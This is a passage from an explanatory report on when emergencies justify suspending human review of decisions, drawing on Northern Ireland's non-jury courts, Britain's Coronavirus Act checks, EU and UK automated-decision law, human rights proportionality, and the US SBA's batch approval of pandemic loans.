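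So there is no sign here that judges convict more readily than juries, but the two could still differ in accuracy. For example, two courts could each try 100 people and convict 50, yet one could make ten times as many wrongful convictions as the other. In the first court, 55 defendants are guilty, and the court convicts 49 of them and one innocent person. In the second, 45 are guilty, and the court convicts 40 of them and ten innocent people.

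In real trials, nobody knows how many defendants were guilty. The cases also differ, because judges sitting alone hear mostly paramilitary cases and juries hear everything else. Prosecutors can even out the conviction rates unintentionally. If they learn that judges want stronger evidence, they will probably drop their weaker cases, and the conviction rate will stay much the same even though the standard has changed.

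Famous miscarriages of justice don't settle the matter either. Juries convicted the Birmingham Six and the Guildford Four, who were imprisoned in England for IRA bombings they had not committed. But a 1990s report that Keir Starmer helped to write, long before he became prime minister, said that Diplock courts were "failing to secure reliable convictions based on properly tested evidence" and that it was harder to raise a reasonable doubt without a jury. The Free Speech Union's *Keir Starmer once warned that scrapping jury trials leads to wrongful convictions* (2026) relays The Telegraph's account of the report. The Free Speech Union had an interest in the finding because it was campaigning against the plan, since abandoned, for more judge-only trials in England and Wales. If the report was right, judges should have convicted more often than juries. The acquittal rates since 2007 don't fit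 that, but they come from a later system that tried far fewer people.

Since verdicts reveal so little, the legal scholars Jackson and Doran (1995) studied the trials themselves in *Judge Without Jury*. They watched 43 trials at Belfast Crown Court between 1989 and 1991, some with juries and some without, read the transcripts, and interviewed judges and barristers. In an ordinary British trial the judge is an umpire between two sides. Jackson and Doran wanted to know whether a judge who also has to decide the verdict starts to investigate the case instead.

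Over 12 months of observation, judges sitting without a jury intervened more often than judges with one, and at different moments, but asked much the same kinds of question. How much they intervened varied greatly, and some did so enough that they might have made it harder for the defence to put its case. Times Higher Education's reviewer concluded from the book that a jury, though unpredictable, makes trials more regular, and that without one much depends on the individual judge's habits.

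Jackson and Doran also considered "case-hardening", the worry that a judge who has heard many defendants say the police beat them into confessing will stop believing such claims. According to the review, they thought the argument was open to challenge and that conviction statistics were too crude to test it. Their own sample was too small to settle the question.

### A larger comparison from New South Wales

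Courts in New South Wales, Australia, hold both kinds of trial in much larger numbers. Bannister's *Acquittals more likely in judge-only criminal trials* reports on a study by the state's crime statistics bureau that compared 805 judge-alone trials with more than 5,000 jury trials between 2011 and 2019. Defendants tried by a judge alone were 12 percentage points more likely to be acquitted, and those convicted got shorter sentences. Judge-alone trials were also two days shorter on average for complex offences and those likely to prejudice a jury.

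The 805 cases are not a random selection, because somebody has to apply for a judge-alone trial in New South Wales. The bureau suggests that weaker prosecution cases may be more likely to go to a judge. If that explains the whole gap, moving an average case from a jury to a judge would not change the chance of acquittal. The bureau also suggests that judges may demand more before they are sure "beyond a reasonable doubt", perhaps because they have to write reasons that an appeal court can scrutinise. If so, more defendants would go free, but we still wouldn't know how many of them were innocent.

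Defendants in Northern Ireland don't apply for trial without a jury, so the Australian result is a poor predictor of their outcomes. It is still evidence against the idea that judges sitting alone necessarily convict more people.

The shorter trials may not carry over either. The lawyers the bureau interviewed attributed them to written evidence, quicker presentation and flexible scheduling, but flexible scheduling can also make a trial longer. In his *Response to Non-Jury Trials Consultation* (2024), Jonathan Hall, Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, describes a Northern Ireland case in which the prosecution finished in October 2022 and the judge acquitted the two remaining defendants in March 2024, almost 18 months later. Hall thinks it inconceivable that a court would have kept a jury waiting that long. He suggests that without jurors to inconvenience, a judge may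 be tempted to schedule hearings around busy lawyers.

### From a list to a certificate

In 2007 the list ended, and a jury became the default in every serious case. A defendant now loses it only if the Director of Public Prosecutions (DPP), Northern Ireland's chief prosecutor, signs a certificate for that particular case. The DPP must first suspect that at least one of four conditions holds:

- The defendant is a present or past member of a banned organisation, or an associate of one.
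- A banned organisation was involved in the offence.
- Someone tried to interfere with the investigation or prosecution, and a banned organisation was involved in the attempt.
- The offence arose from religious or political hostility.

The DPP must then be satisfied that, because of this, a jury trial might impair the administration of justice. So, at least in law, a defendant who once belonged to a paramilitary group doesn't automatically lose the right to a jury trial.

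The police compile a file. Prosecutors ask them whether the conditions are met and look at the intelligence, and the request then goes up through the prosecution service to the DPP. This takes much more work than reading the charge sheet and results in far fewer trials without juries, recently about ten a year, or less than 1 per cent of Crown Court cases.

Peace must explain some of that fall, but yearly figures in the Northern Ireland Office's *Non-Jury Trials* (2025), the government's response to its consultation, suggest the new rule also mattered a good deal. Cases without juries fell from 64 in 2007 to 17 in 2009, while shooting incidents rose from 47 to 75 and bombings from 21 to 51. The evidence isn't conclusive, because trials come a year or more after the offences and violence had fallen sharply before 2007.

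The certificate covers fewer cases than the list did, but its conditions are broad. The first condition covers members, former members and their associates, and has applied to 93 per cent of certificates on average. The third, an actual attempt to interfere with the case, has applied to only about 7 per cent. Byrne (2026), in *Report of the Independent Reviewer*, counts one such case among the 18 certificates in the year to July 2025. The power exists because paramilitaries might tamper with juries, but prosecutors mostly use it because of the defendant's links to them. Attempts may be rare partly because a trial without a jury removes the reason to threaten jurors.

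A certificate can also cover crimes that are little like those on the old list. In 2010 a republican from County Tyrone and his wife, charged with mortgage fraud, went to court to get a jury and lost. A list of offences could cover a couple like them only by including fraud, and it would then cover everyone else accused of fraud.

The system then depends on how well the DPP uses this discretion. Byrne, whom the government appointed to review these powers, read every application from the year to July 2025. He found that prosecutors examined them carefully and sometimes asked the police for more information. His figures since 2007 add up to 340 certificates and 30 refusals, so the DPP has turned down about 8 per cent of requests. The police may send only strong requests, or the DPP may be reluctant to refuse, and the refusal rate alone isn't enough to establish which.

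The Committee on the Administration of Justice, a human rights group in Belfast, objected that prosecutors decide whether there will be a jury, when a court should make that decision. This seems to be the most serious weakness of the certificate, because the prosecution is one side of the case. Defendants have little chance to object, since they can challenge a certificate only for dishonesty, bad faith or something exceptional, such as an error of law. They learn from the certificate which conditions apply, but the intelligence behind it may remain secret.

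### Whether the public accepted it

Republicans called the Diplock courts "conveyor-belt justice". Lord Trimble, a former leader of the Ulster Unionist Party, told The Detail around 2011 that the courts were "totally uncontroversial" and that the public was content with them. Both views are partisan, so neither is evidence of what the population as a whole thought.

Some verdicts would have strengthened republican distrust even if they were sound. Diplock courts cleared police officers of killing six unarmed republican suspects in the "shoot-to-kill" cases of the 1980s. Between 1981 and 1985 they also tried people on the testimony of "supergrasses", former paramilitaries who informed on their colleagues in return for immunity. A jury might have reached the same verdicts, but the public could then have blamed twelve ordinary people instead of a judge employed by the state.

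The Committee on the Administration of Justice objected that announcing that there is a danger to the jury makes the defendant look guilty before the trial starts. An agency could do the same harm to an applicant by telling a bank that it had singled them out for special treatment.

Going without a jury can also protect the defendant. Prosecutions over killings in the Troubles get heavy press coverage, and jurors may have strong feelings about the accused. The fourth condition lets the DPP send such a case to a judge sitting alone. In a 2019 judgment, Lord Kerr called the need for the DPP's power "obvious" because it is hard to be confident that a jury is unbiased.

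### Nine renewals

Parliament has extended the 2007 provisions nine times, for two years each time. In 2021 ministers hoped "that it will be the last" extension, according to Irish Legal News' *Non-jury courts set to continue in Northern Ireland*. Parliament extended the provisions again in 2023 and in July 2025, and they now run until 31 July 2027.

Before the latest renewal, the Northern Ireland Office received 17 responses to its consultation. It counted nine in favour of an extension (most of them reluctant), three against and five undecided. The government decided that there had not been "sufficient change in the security situation" to let the power lapse.

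By some measures, Northern Ireland has changed a great deal since the peace agreement of 1998. The security situation caused 55 deaths that year, none in 2023 and one in 2024. Paramilitary shootings and beatings injured or killed 332 people in 2001 and 28 in 2024. But progress since 2007 has been less even, and intimidation still made 226 households homeless in 2023/24, though that figure includes cases of racial abuse and antisocial behaviour. A working group of lawyers, police and court officials chose these and other indicators to help ministers decide when the power was no longer necessary. But without a set level at which the power should end, ministers can always find an indicator that still looks bad.

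The strongest evidence would come from juries, but the system can't produce it. Judges canvassed for the consultation reported no intimidation of jurors or witnesses in the previous two years, but supporters of the power can reply that the most dangerous cases had no jurors to intimidate. Bias is even harder to study because the law forbids asking jurors about their deliberations. The government accepted both points but still renewed the power.

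An agency that stops reviewing a class of decisions faces the same difficulty, because it can no longer point to errors its reviewers are catching. It can get around this by still sending a small random sample of those cases to a human reviewer. Northern Ireland could hardly have tested jury trials this way, because doing so would have exposed jurors to paramilitaries.

Byrne argues in his June 2026 report that, because nobody has defined "sufficient change", the test makes critics prove that the power is no longer necessary, when the government ought to prove that it still is. He suggests considering whether to let the power expire in 2027 and rely on the *Criminal Justice Act 2003*, adapted if necessary. Under that Act, the prosecution must apply to a judge with evidence of a "real and present danger" of jury tampering, and the judge must also find that reasonable protection for the jury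 would not be enough.

That would be a much narrower power. In the three years before the 2024 consultation, courts used the Northern Ireland rules for 28 trials and the 2003 Act for none. The Act covers jury tampering but not biased jurors, so relying on it would leave a gap. Prosecutors would also need evidence they could put before a court, but what they have is often secret intelligence.

The government says it wants to end the power when it is safe to do so. In 2025 a minister told a Commons committee that officials would spend two years examining how to "move away from those provisions". An MP quoted that promise back to ministers in Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Court Reform Debate* (2025). As of October 2026 the power remains in force, 53 years after the first Diplock courts.

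### List or certificate

| | List of offences, 1973–2007 | Certificate for each case, since 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| What removes the jury | The charge | The chief prosecutor's decision |
| If no official acts | No jury | Jury |
| Work for each case | Almost none, unless someone seeks an exemption | A police file, an intelligence check and an application |
| Likely mistake | Takes in cases with no paramilitary link | Misjudges the risk in a particular case |
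| Average cases a year | 64 in the last five years | About 10 in recent years |

A lending agency could use either method. With a list, it might suspend review for every loan application below £10,000. Staff could apply the rule in seconds, outsiders could check whether they had followed it, and no manager could quietly add a case. But the rule would also cover applications that obviously need review, and fraudsters who learned of it would ask for just under £10,000 to avoid scrutiny.

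With certificates, an official would decide that a particular application could go without review. To decide sensibly, the official would have to look at the application, which is a large part of what a reviewer does. If a review takes 15 minutes and a certificate takes five, certifying 100,000 applications would take more than 8,300 hours to save 25,000. An official in a hurry would probably start signing everything, and the agency would be back to nominal review. Certificates work in Northern Ireland because the DPP considers only a couple of dozen requests a year. They are much better suited to a few grave decisions, such as whether to cut off a hospital's network during a cyberattack, than to many small ones.

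For large numbers of cases, the agency has little choice but to use a list, but it can make a better one than Northern Ireland's 1973 law did. That law listed offences, while the worry was paramilitary influence over jurors, and the two overlapped only partly. An agency should list cases by the feature that makes review unnecessary or impossible, as far as its records allow. If it is skipping review because it already knows the applicants, "repeat applicants whose bank details have not changed" is a better class than "small loans".

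An agency should also make it easy to take a case off the list. Under the Diplock system, that power belonged to the Attorney General, a member of the government that had written the list. An agency could let any employee who notices something odd remove a case, and let applicants remove their own by asking for a person to decide. This takes staff time only when someone uses it. People whose workload would fall if a case were added to the list should not have the power to add it.

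## Writing the legal authority and the end date

After choosing which cases can skip human review, an agency needs legal authority to skip it. That could be an Act of Parliament, a minister's regulation or, where the law already allows it, an order from the head of the agency. Whatever its form, the text should answer six questions:

- What is the emergency?
- Which cases lose review?
- Who can start the suspension, and who can stop it?
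- What takes the place of review?
- What must the agency report, and to whom?
- When does the suspension end if nobody does anything?

After a flood, for example, a lending agency's order might let loan officers skip reading applications from repeat customers in the flooded counties whose bank details have not changed. The head of the agency could start the suspension only after the government had declared a disaster, but either the head or the agency's auditor could stop it. Officers would still read 500 randomly chosen applications a week, along with any from applicants who asked for a person to review theirs. Each week the agency would publish the number of unreviewed loans and the errors it had found. The order would end after 60 days, and any undecided applications would go to an officer.

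The 60-day limit is a sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 also had one. The Act relaxed three human checks, and what happened to each of them afterward was very different.

### Three checks that Britain relaxed

None of the three checks involved a computer. In each case the Act removed a second check but left a qualified person in charge of the decision, which is a smaller change than an agency makes when it lets software decide alone.

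| Check | Who would still decide | When the relaxation was in force | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doctor's opinion before detention under the Mental Health Act | One doctor and a mental health professional | Never, in England | Ministers ended it early, in December 2020 |
| Second doctor's certificate before a cremation | One doctor and the crematorium's medical referee | March 2020 to March 2022 | The certificate never came back |
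| Jury at inquests into suspected Covid deaths | The coroner | March 2020 to June 2026 | Ministers extended it twice and Parliament replaced it once before it apparently lapsed |

Mental health detention normally requires recommendations from two doctors. Section 10 of the Act would have allowed it on one doctor's recommendation if finding a second was impractical or would cause undesirable delay. A minister first had to bring the section into force, and a mental health professional then had to decide that the particular patient could not wait. Ministers never brought it into force in England. Ordinary law already allowed emergency admission for up to 72 hours on one doctor's recommendation, which probably made the new power less necessary.

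The government's *Two monthly report on the status on the non-devolved provisions* (2021) says that the staff's resilience and several adaptations, including video assessments, helped to make the emergency power unnecessary. It says ministers removed the power so that patients and their families could be sure nobody would use it. But in January 2021 the High Court ruled that a doctor must be physically present to examine a patient for detention, which meant the video assessments had been unlawful. They had rested only on guidance, without the parliamentary debate and conditions that applied to section 10. A committee of MPs later criticised the government for using guidance to change the law during the pandemic, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Parliament was not given enough of a say on Coronavirus Act*.

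**The second cremation certificate** came from a doctor independent of the one who had certified the death. Section 19 dropped it for every cremation that did not involve a coroner, whether or not the person had Covid. This must have covered hundreds of thousands of deaths a year, but the broad scope made sense because a shortage of doctors delays all funerals.

The Chief Coroner's Office's *Summary of the Coronavirus Act 2020 Provisions Relevant to Coroners* explains that any doctor could sign the one remaining form without having seen the patient. Some protection remained, because at least one doctor should have seen the patient in the 28 days before death or viewed the body afterwards, and the crematorium's medical referee could consult the coroner before authorising the cremation.

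The certificate had a poor record as a safeguard. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered about 215 of his patients, and other doctors had signed cremation forms for many of them. A signature based on a colleague's account is close to nominal review, so losing the certificate may have done little harm.

Section 19 expired on 24 March 2022. That month, NHS England's *Death certification processes* (2022) told doctors to keep using one certificate, because the government did not intend to bring back the second. Ministers planned to replace it with medical examiners, senior doctors who independently scrutinise causes of death. The Department of Health and Social Care (2022) argued in the January 2022 edition of the two-monthly report that briefly reviving the old form would cause confusion. Many hospitals already had medical examiners, but they did not become compulsory in England and Wales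 until September 2024. The law therefore required neither check for two and a half years after the emergency power ended.

Juries at inquests are unusual in England and Wales, but the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 requires one if the coroner suspects that the person died of a notifiable disease, meaning one that doctors must report to the authorities. Covid became notifiable in March 2020. Without section 30 of the Coronavirus Act, every inquest into a suspected Covid death would have needed seven to 11 jurors during a lockdown. Coroners could still call a jury if they wanted to.

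The Department of Health and Social Care's May 2022 report estimates that the rule would have meant 25,000 extra jury inquests. That looks high, because most Covid deaths were natural and never reached a coroner, and in 2020 coroners recorded only 3,845 natural-cause conclusions at inquests for all diseases. But even a few hundred more jury inquests would have been a serious burden, since coroners normally hold only about 450 to 575 a year and held just 239 in 2020.

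### Six years of inquests without juries

Section 30 should have expired in March 2022. Ministers first extended it by up to six months, to avoid a gap before its replacement, section 42 of the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022, took over on 28 June. They had wanted to make the change permanent. The Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2024) says the new provision was temporary because of concerns about treating Covid differently from other notifiable diseases for ever. It would last two years, and the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, could then extend it for up to two more if that was "expedient". (The May 2022 report called the change permanent in one place and gave its two-year limit in another.)

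In early 2024 the ministry asked all coroners how much they relied on the provision. Only 52 replied, and most of those had rarely or never used it. But 24 coroners, many in big cities, predicted a significant effect on their work if it lapsed, because they were still clearing inquests from the pandemic. The ministry chose the full two years.

The 24 coroners had a reasonable point, since inquests can take years and bereaved families were already waiting. But the problem had changed from the danger of putting jurors in a room together in 2020 to a backlog by 2024. "Expedient" is also a weak test, because a minister can meet it by showing that the power is useful.

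The ministry's reason for choosing the maximum period is less convincing. It says a shorter extension would have produced too few cases to assess fairly what would happen when the provision expired. But more inquests without juries could show how often coroners used the provision, not how well they would cope without it. The ministry could have learned more by letting the provision lapse in a few areas first.

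The Chief Coroner warned in *Jury inquests*, a guide for coroners, that the provision would expire on 27 June 2026 unless ministers extended it again. UK Parliament's *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 Work packageable things*, a list of regulations under the 2022 Act, showed no new extension in July 2026. The official text of the 2009 Act, updated to 11 August, still gave the June end date. The suspension therefore seems to have lapsed, six years and three months after it began. Northern Ireland's equivalent expired on 25 March 2022, according to the *Coronavirus Act 2020*, although coroners there may have had a smaller backlog.

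Inquests that coroners opened while the provision was in force can still finish without a jury. That spares families from starting again, but the effects of a suspension can last well beyond its end date. An agency suspending review of automated decisions should likewise say what will happen to cases that are open on the last day. It can send most of them to a reviewer.

### How the Act was supposed to end

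Section 89 of the *Coronavirus Act 2020* made the Act expire after two years by default, with some exceptions. Section 90 let ministers end a provision sooner or extend it by up to six months at a time. Section 88 let them suspend most provisions and revive them later.

Ending a power early was in one respect harder than extending it. Both Houses of Parliament had to approve regulations for early expiry before they took effect, but the regulations that extended section 30 took effect on 24 March 2022, the day after ministers laid them before Parliament. The Commons approved them five days later and the Lords on 25 April. Urgent extensions may sometimes need this procedure, but ministers had known the expiry date for two years.

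Every six months the Commons also voted on whether the temporary provisions should expire. The Hansard Society's *Coronavirus Act renewal into the sunset* describes this vote as a compromise with MPs who had wanted a shorter Act. But MPs could only keep or reject the temporary powers together. David Davis, a Conservative MP, warned before the Act passed that this would make the review "a rubber stamp", according to the CVRO (2021), a University of Birmingham project on the scrutiny of pandemic law. To vote against the inquest rule, an MP would also have had to vote against sick pay from the first day of illness. Voting on each power separately would take more time but would let MPs reject one and keep the others.

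MPs also had little time to read the evidence. In March 2021 the government published its one-year report on the Act three days before the vote.

The two-monthly reports were more regular. They had to show whether each UK-wide power and each power that applied to England was in force, and whether ministers had changed its status. The health secretary also had to declare that the status of the provisions was appropriate. The law did not require him to say how often anyone had used a power or what had gone wrong. The Department of Health and Social Care usually described the use of each power anyway, but it held no figures on how many deaths with a Covid diagnosis had gone to coroners, so it could not say how many inquests section 30 had affected. In March 2022 the department apologised for leaving two sick pay provisions for Northern Ireland out of all eleven previous reports.

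An agency that suspends human review should have to publish the number of cases decided without it, the error rate in a random sample, and the number of complaints and reversals. This would take little effort, because the agency's computers already record each decision.

### What the end dates achieved

Ministers ended 20 of the Act's temporary UK-wide and English provisions early. The detention power was easy to give up because no hospital had come to depend on it. But ministers did not give up every unused power early. They could also close ports if border staff were ill, and although they never used this power, they kept it as a precaution until March 2022.

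Dropping the cremation certificate and the inquest juries saved work every week, and restoring either would have meant finding doctors or jurors again. A sunset clause requires someone to justify renewal, which officials with a backlog can usually do, but it doesn't make the old safeguard any easier to restore. Suspending human review is likely to make an agency dependent on the suspension in the same way, because it may move its reviewers to other jobs within weeks. The legal authority could reduce that risk by requiring the agency to keep enough trained reviewers to restart reviews.

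A sunset clause still makes a difference when a government loses interest in keeping a rule. The inquest rule ended in 2026 because nobody renewed it, whereas removing a permanent rule would have required a new Act. Parliament also had to approve each extension, although it could only accept or reject the regulations, not amend them. Non-jury trials in Northern Ireland also have an end date, but Parliament has renewed them nine times. An end date probably works best when the law also limits the number of renewals or sets a stricter test for each one.

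The Act also contained a useful alternative to suspending review, which was to keep the checks but add reviewers and allow more time. Judicial commissioners are senior judges who check ministers' decisions to issue surveillance warrants. In case too many of them fell ill, section 22 allowed temporary commissioners, and ten served for six months. Another section lengthened the time limit for checking urgent warrants after they were issued.

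If the text of an emergency power does not name the emergency, a later government can use the power for something else. In an article for the Legal Action Group, a legal charity, Alexandra Sinclair notes that a Lords committee found several powers, including one to postpone elections, were not expressly tied to the coronavirus. The inquest rule, by contrast, applied only to suspected Covid deaths.

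### Data protection law and emergencies

European and British law already have rules on automated decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan would normally count. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve whatever the score suggests.

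None of the article's three exceptions mentions emergencies. A company can automate a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents, but it must then provide human intervention on request. The third exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, if that law includes "suitable measures" to protect people. An emergency law could use this exception to remove human review before decisions take effect.

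It is less clear whether a government could also remove review after the decision. The article requires human intervention on request for decisions based on a contract or consent, but does not repeat the requirement for decisions authorised by law. Recital 71, which is explanatory and not binding, says the safeguards should include human intervention in every case. A government that closed appeals would take a considerable legal risk.

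Article 23 also lets EU or national legislation restrict the right for purposes such as public security and public health, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and respects the essence of the right. Hungary took a similar step in May 2020, suspending responses to people exercising their data protection rights, including those in Article 22, where the data concerned the coronavirus. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, responded in June with its *Statement on restrictions on data subject rights in connection to the state of emergency in Member States* (2020). The board said that a pandemic alone was not enough to justify restrictions and that suspending rights without a clear time limit would be incompatible with their essence. So in the EU an emergency can justify dropping some human review, but this requires legislation and an agency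 cannot do it on its own initiative.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The new text would list the cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed and let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. Unreviewed decisions would become easier to make in ordinary times, but the proposal contains no special rule for emergencies.

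In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations can now generally make significant decisions by machine without human review beforehand, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. Article 22C requires them to tell people about such decisions and let them appeal to a person. A British lender can therefore stop reading applications in advance even when there is no emergency, but it still needs someone to answer complaints. The articles contain no general emergency exception to that requirement, though a separate exemption applies where national security or defence requires it.

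Calling something an emergency can make the British rules stricter. The 2025 Act created a list of "recognised legitimate interests" that private organisations can rely on when they use personal data, including responding to an emergency. But Article 22B forbids solely automated significant decisions that rely even partly on that list. A company that cites the emergency to justify its use of data must involve a person meaningfully in the decision or find another legal basis.

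Ministers could get around much of this by making regulations under Article 22D, which need the approval of both Houses. These can declare that human involvement in certain kinds of decision does or does not count as meaningful. In a crisis, ministers could in principle declare that approving loans in batches counts as meaningful involvement. The decisions would then no longer count as solely automated, so applicants would also lose the safeguards in Article 22C. Ministers might be reluctant to defend such a regulation in Parliament, and a court might strike it down, but the Act does not clearly rule it out.

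### The AI Act and the Digital Services Act

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people for credit or public benefits. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

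Neither article requires a person to read every case. The main exception is that when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities are exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. A benefits agency could therefore stop case-by-case review and still comply with Article 14, as long as competent staff could watch the system and intervene.

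A high-risk system normally has to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before anyone uses it. Article 46, the emergency provision, allows national authorities to let a particular system start earlier for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting life and health. The permission lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues. The authority may grant it only if it concludes that the system meets the substantive requirements, including the Article 14 duty to make human oversight possible, so that duty still applies in an emergency.

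In the most urgent cases, police and civil protection services can start using a system and ask for permission during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the system's outputs. A badly designed system could therefore run for a while before anyone outside those services examines it, and people could be arrested because of its outputs before they are discarded.

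These duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law of July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, there are few duties for Article 46 to relax. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

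The Digital Services Act lets online platforms delete posts automatically but requires human involvement when users complain, which they can do for at least six months afterwards. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise decisions on those complaints, and the platform may not decide them solely by automated means. Small platforms are mostly exempt. This requirement has no exception for emergencies, so a platform whose moderators cannot come to work may still let software remove posts but may not let it decide the complaints alone.

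Article 36 of the same Act covers crises, meaning serious threats to public security or public health across a significant part of the EU. In a crisis, the European Commission can require the largest platforms and search engines to assess how their services contribute to the threat, take proportionate measures against it and report back. The measures can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more. Article 36 gives platforms extra duties and does not suspend Article 20(6). The two could conflict in practice, because a platform under pressure to remove dangerous posts quickly will probably receive more complaints when it has fewer people to handle them.

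### When human rights law allows an exception

A government that wants to go further than these laws allow can change them, but it also has to respect human rights treaties. Most of the rights that automated decisions affect, such as privacy and property, already have limits built into them. A state can restrict them if the law provides for it and the restriction is proportionate to a legitimate aim. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), Britain's Supreme Court divided proportionality into four questions:

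- Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
- Does the measure help to achieve it?
- Would a less intrusive measure have done?
- Is the balance between the individual and the community fair?

Suspensions of review are most likely to fail on the third question. An agency that could have reviewed the riskiest quarter of its files, or borrowed staff, will struggle to show that it had to suspend all review.

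Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state derogate, or formally set aside some of its obligations for a time, only in a war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". A surge in loan applications would be very unlikely to qualify. Even during the pandemic, Britain passed the Coronavirus Act without derogating. A state that does derogate must go no further than the situation strictly requires, and must tell the Council of Europe what it is doing and why. Some rights, including the ban on torture, have no exceptions.

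The European Court of Human Rights has applied the test in several cases where a state removed a human check, a judge's review of detention. In *Brannigan and McBride v United Kingdom* (1993), it accepted that police in Northern Ireland could hold terrorism suspects for up to seven days without bringing them before a judge. Suspects could still challenge their detention in court, and they could see a lawyer after 48 hours. In *Aksoy v Turkey* (1996), the court accepted that there was an emergency in south-east Turkey but ruled that it did not justify holding a man for at least 14 days without bringing him before a judge. He had no access to a lawyer, a doctor or his family. The court considered both the length of the delay and the remaining safeguards. By the same reasoning, a government would find it easier to defend unreviewed automated decisions if people could still appeal to a person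 within days.

A suspension can also be unlawful because of which cases it covers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain derogated so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. In 2004 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted that there was an emergency but ruled the detentions disproportionate and discriminatory, because British suspects who posed the same threat remained free. An agency that suspended review only for foreign applicants would face a similar objection.

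The treaties set no fixed time limit. The United Nations Human Rights Committee says that measures under the equivalent article of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights must be temporary and last no longer than strictly necessary. The Strasbourg court has been more lenient. In 2009 it noted that it had never expressly required an emergency to be temporary, but said that the length of an emergency could affect whether the response was proportionate. A suspension justified in the first week, when no spare reviewers exist, may therefore be unlawful in the sixth month, when the agency has had time to train some.

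## Approving applications in bulk: US pandemic loans

The US Small Business Administration decided to stop reading many pandemic loan applications. The best records of that decision are an email a software company sent the agency on 30 March 2020 and an internal memo, dated 7 April, about paying a contractor. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis obtained both. They show how an agency can suspend human review through instructions to a supplier.

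The loans came from the Economic Injury Disaster Loan programme, which normally helped businesses after hurricanes and floods. The SBA capped its pandemic loans at $150,000 or $500,000 until September 2021, when it raised the limit to $2 million. It also gave businesses grants of up to $10,000.

### From 65,000 applications a year to 4.5 million

In 2018 the SBA looked for a contractor to recommend which applications to approve, and asked for enough capacity to handle a surge of a million in 60 days, or about 12 a minute. On 31 March 2020 it received more than 680,000 applications, or about 470 a minute. By 10 April the total had reached 4.5 million.

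The SBA's website was overloaded and was down for almost six and a half hours on 25 March, according to *Inspection of Small Business Administration's Initial Disaster Assistance Response* (2020), a report by the agency's own watchdog, SBA OIG. The SBA had also begun to drop checks before the new software existed. In memos from 18 March onwards, it stopped asking most businesses for tax returns and began to accept a minimum credit score as enough evidence that a business could repay.

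The CARES Act, the main US relief law of March 2020, made checking harder by restricting the SBA's use of applicants' tax information until January 2021. SBA officials later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that this information had been their main protection against fraud. Without it, reading every file in April 2020 would have caught less fraud than it did before the pandemic, even if reviewers had plenty of time.

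### How the batches worked

The contractor, RER Solutions, was a small firm that relied on a larger one, Rocket Loans. Rocket Loans brought in an affiliate, Rapid Financial Services, to build a new system. Rapid's software compared each application with outside records of identities, bank accounts, credit, phone numbers and email addresses. It then recommended that the SBA approve the application, refuse it or have someone review it.

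An application with serious warnings normally went to a loan officer and then to a team leader, who made the final decision. Applications without such warnings went straight to a team leader. Rapid had planned for staff to examine applications one at a time, but the SBA asked for a way to approve as many as 500 at once. In practice, a batch held 25 to 50 applications.

This replaced the old two-employee rule with arguably no review at all, since the team leader could not open the files. In the email of 30 March, Rapid's chief technology officer described the batch approval as the "only inherently governmental check" before the money went out. US law reserves some decisions for government staff, so a contractor could not approve the loans alone. The team leader gave official approval with a click, without judging the applications, so the review was purely nominal.

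The fraud indicators that the SBA allowed in batched files, up to two in each, came from a list that it considered minor:

- an email address that failed validation
- a phone number with no link to the business or its owner
- a location outside the United States
- a business whose registration the software could not confirm

One SBA employee remembered no flagged applications in the batches. The memo, the inspector general's findings and the contractor's account all contradict this. The contractor had an interest in showing that it had followed instructions, but the memo is strong evidence against the employee's recollection.

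To judge whether the last indicator on the list deserved a reviewer's time, the SBA would have needed to know how common it was among both honest applicants and fraudsters. Just over half of the fraud prosecutions that the Select Subcommittee examined involved fictitious or inactive businesses, and many of those had no registration. But many honest sole traders may also have had no registration that the software could find.

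The estimate that up to 1.6 million applications were approved unread comes from comparing two sets of figures. By June 2021 the SBA had approved about 3.8 million loans. According to Rapid's data, about 2.2 million of these had gone to manual review, and the system had sent about 1.6 million applications straight to team leaders. Since these two numbers add up to 3.8 million, the team leaders must have approved nearly everything the software sent them.

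The 1.6 million is a maximum because the SBA cut back batch approval in August 2020, ten months before the data end. It had approved 3.3 million loans by then and approved only about half a million more by June 2021. Even if all the later loans went straight to team leaders, about 1.1 million earlier ones must have done so too. If everything sent straight to a team leader before August went into a batch, between 28 and 41 per cent of the 3.9 million loans the SBA eventually approved had no human review.

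### What the approval rates can't show

The SBA approved nearly all the batched applications but fewer than half of those that the software sent for manual review. The software was designed to send reviewers the more suspicious applications, so these rates don't show that reviewers would have refused half of the batched applications too, or that they stopped an enormous amount of fraud in the ones they did see.

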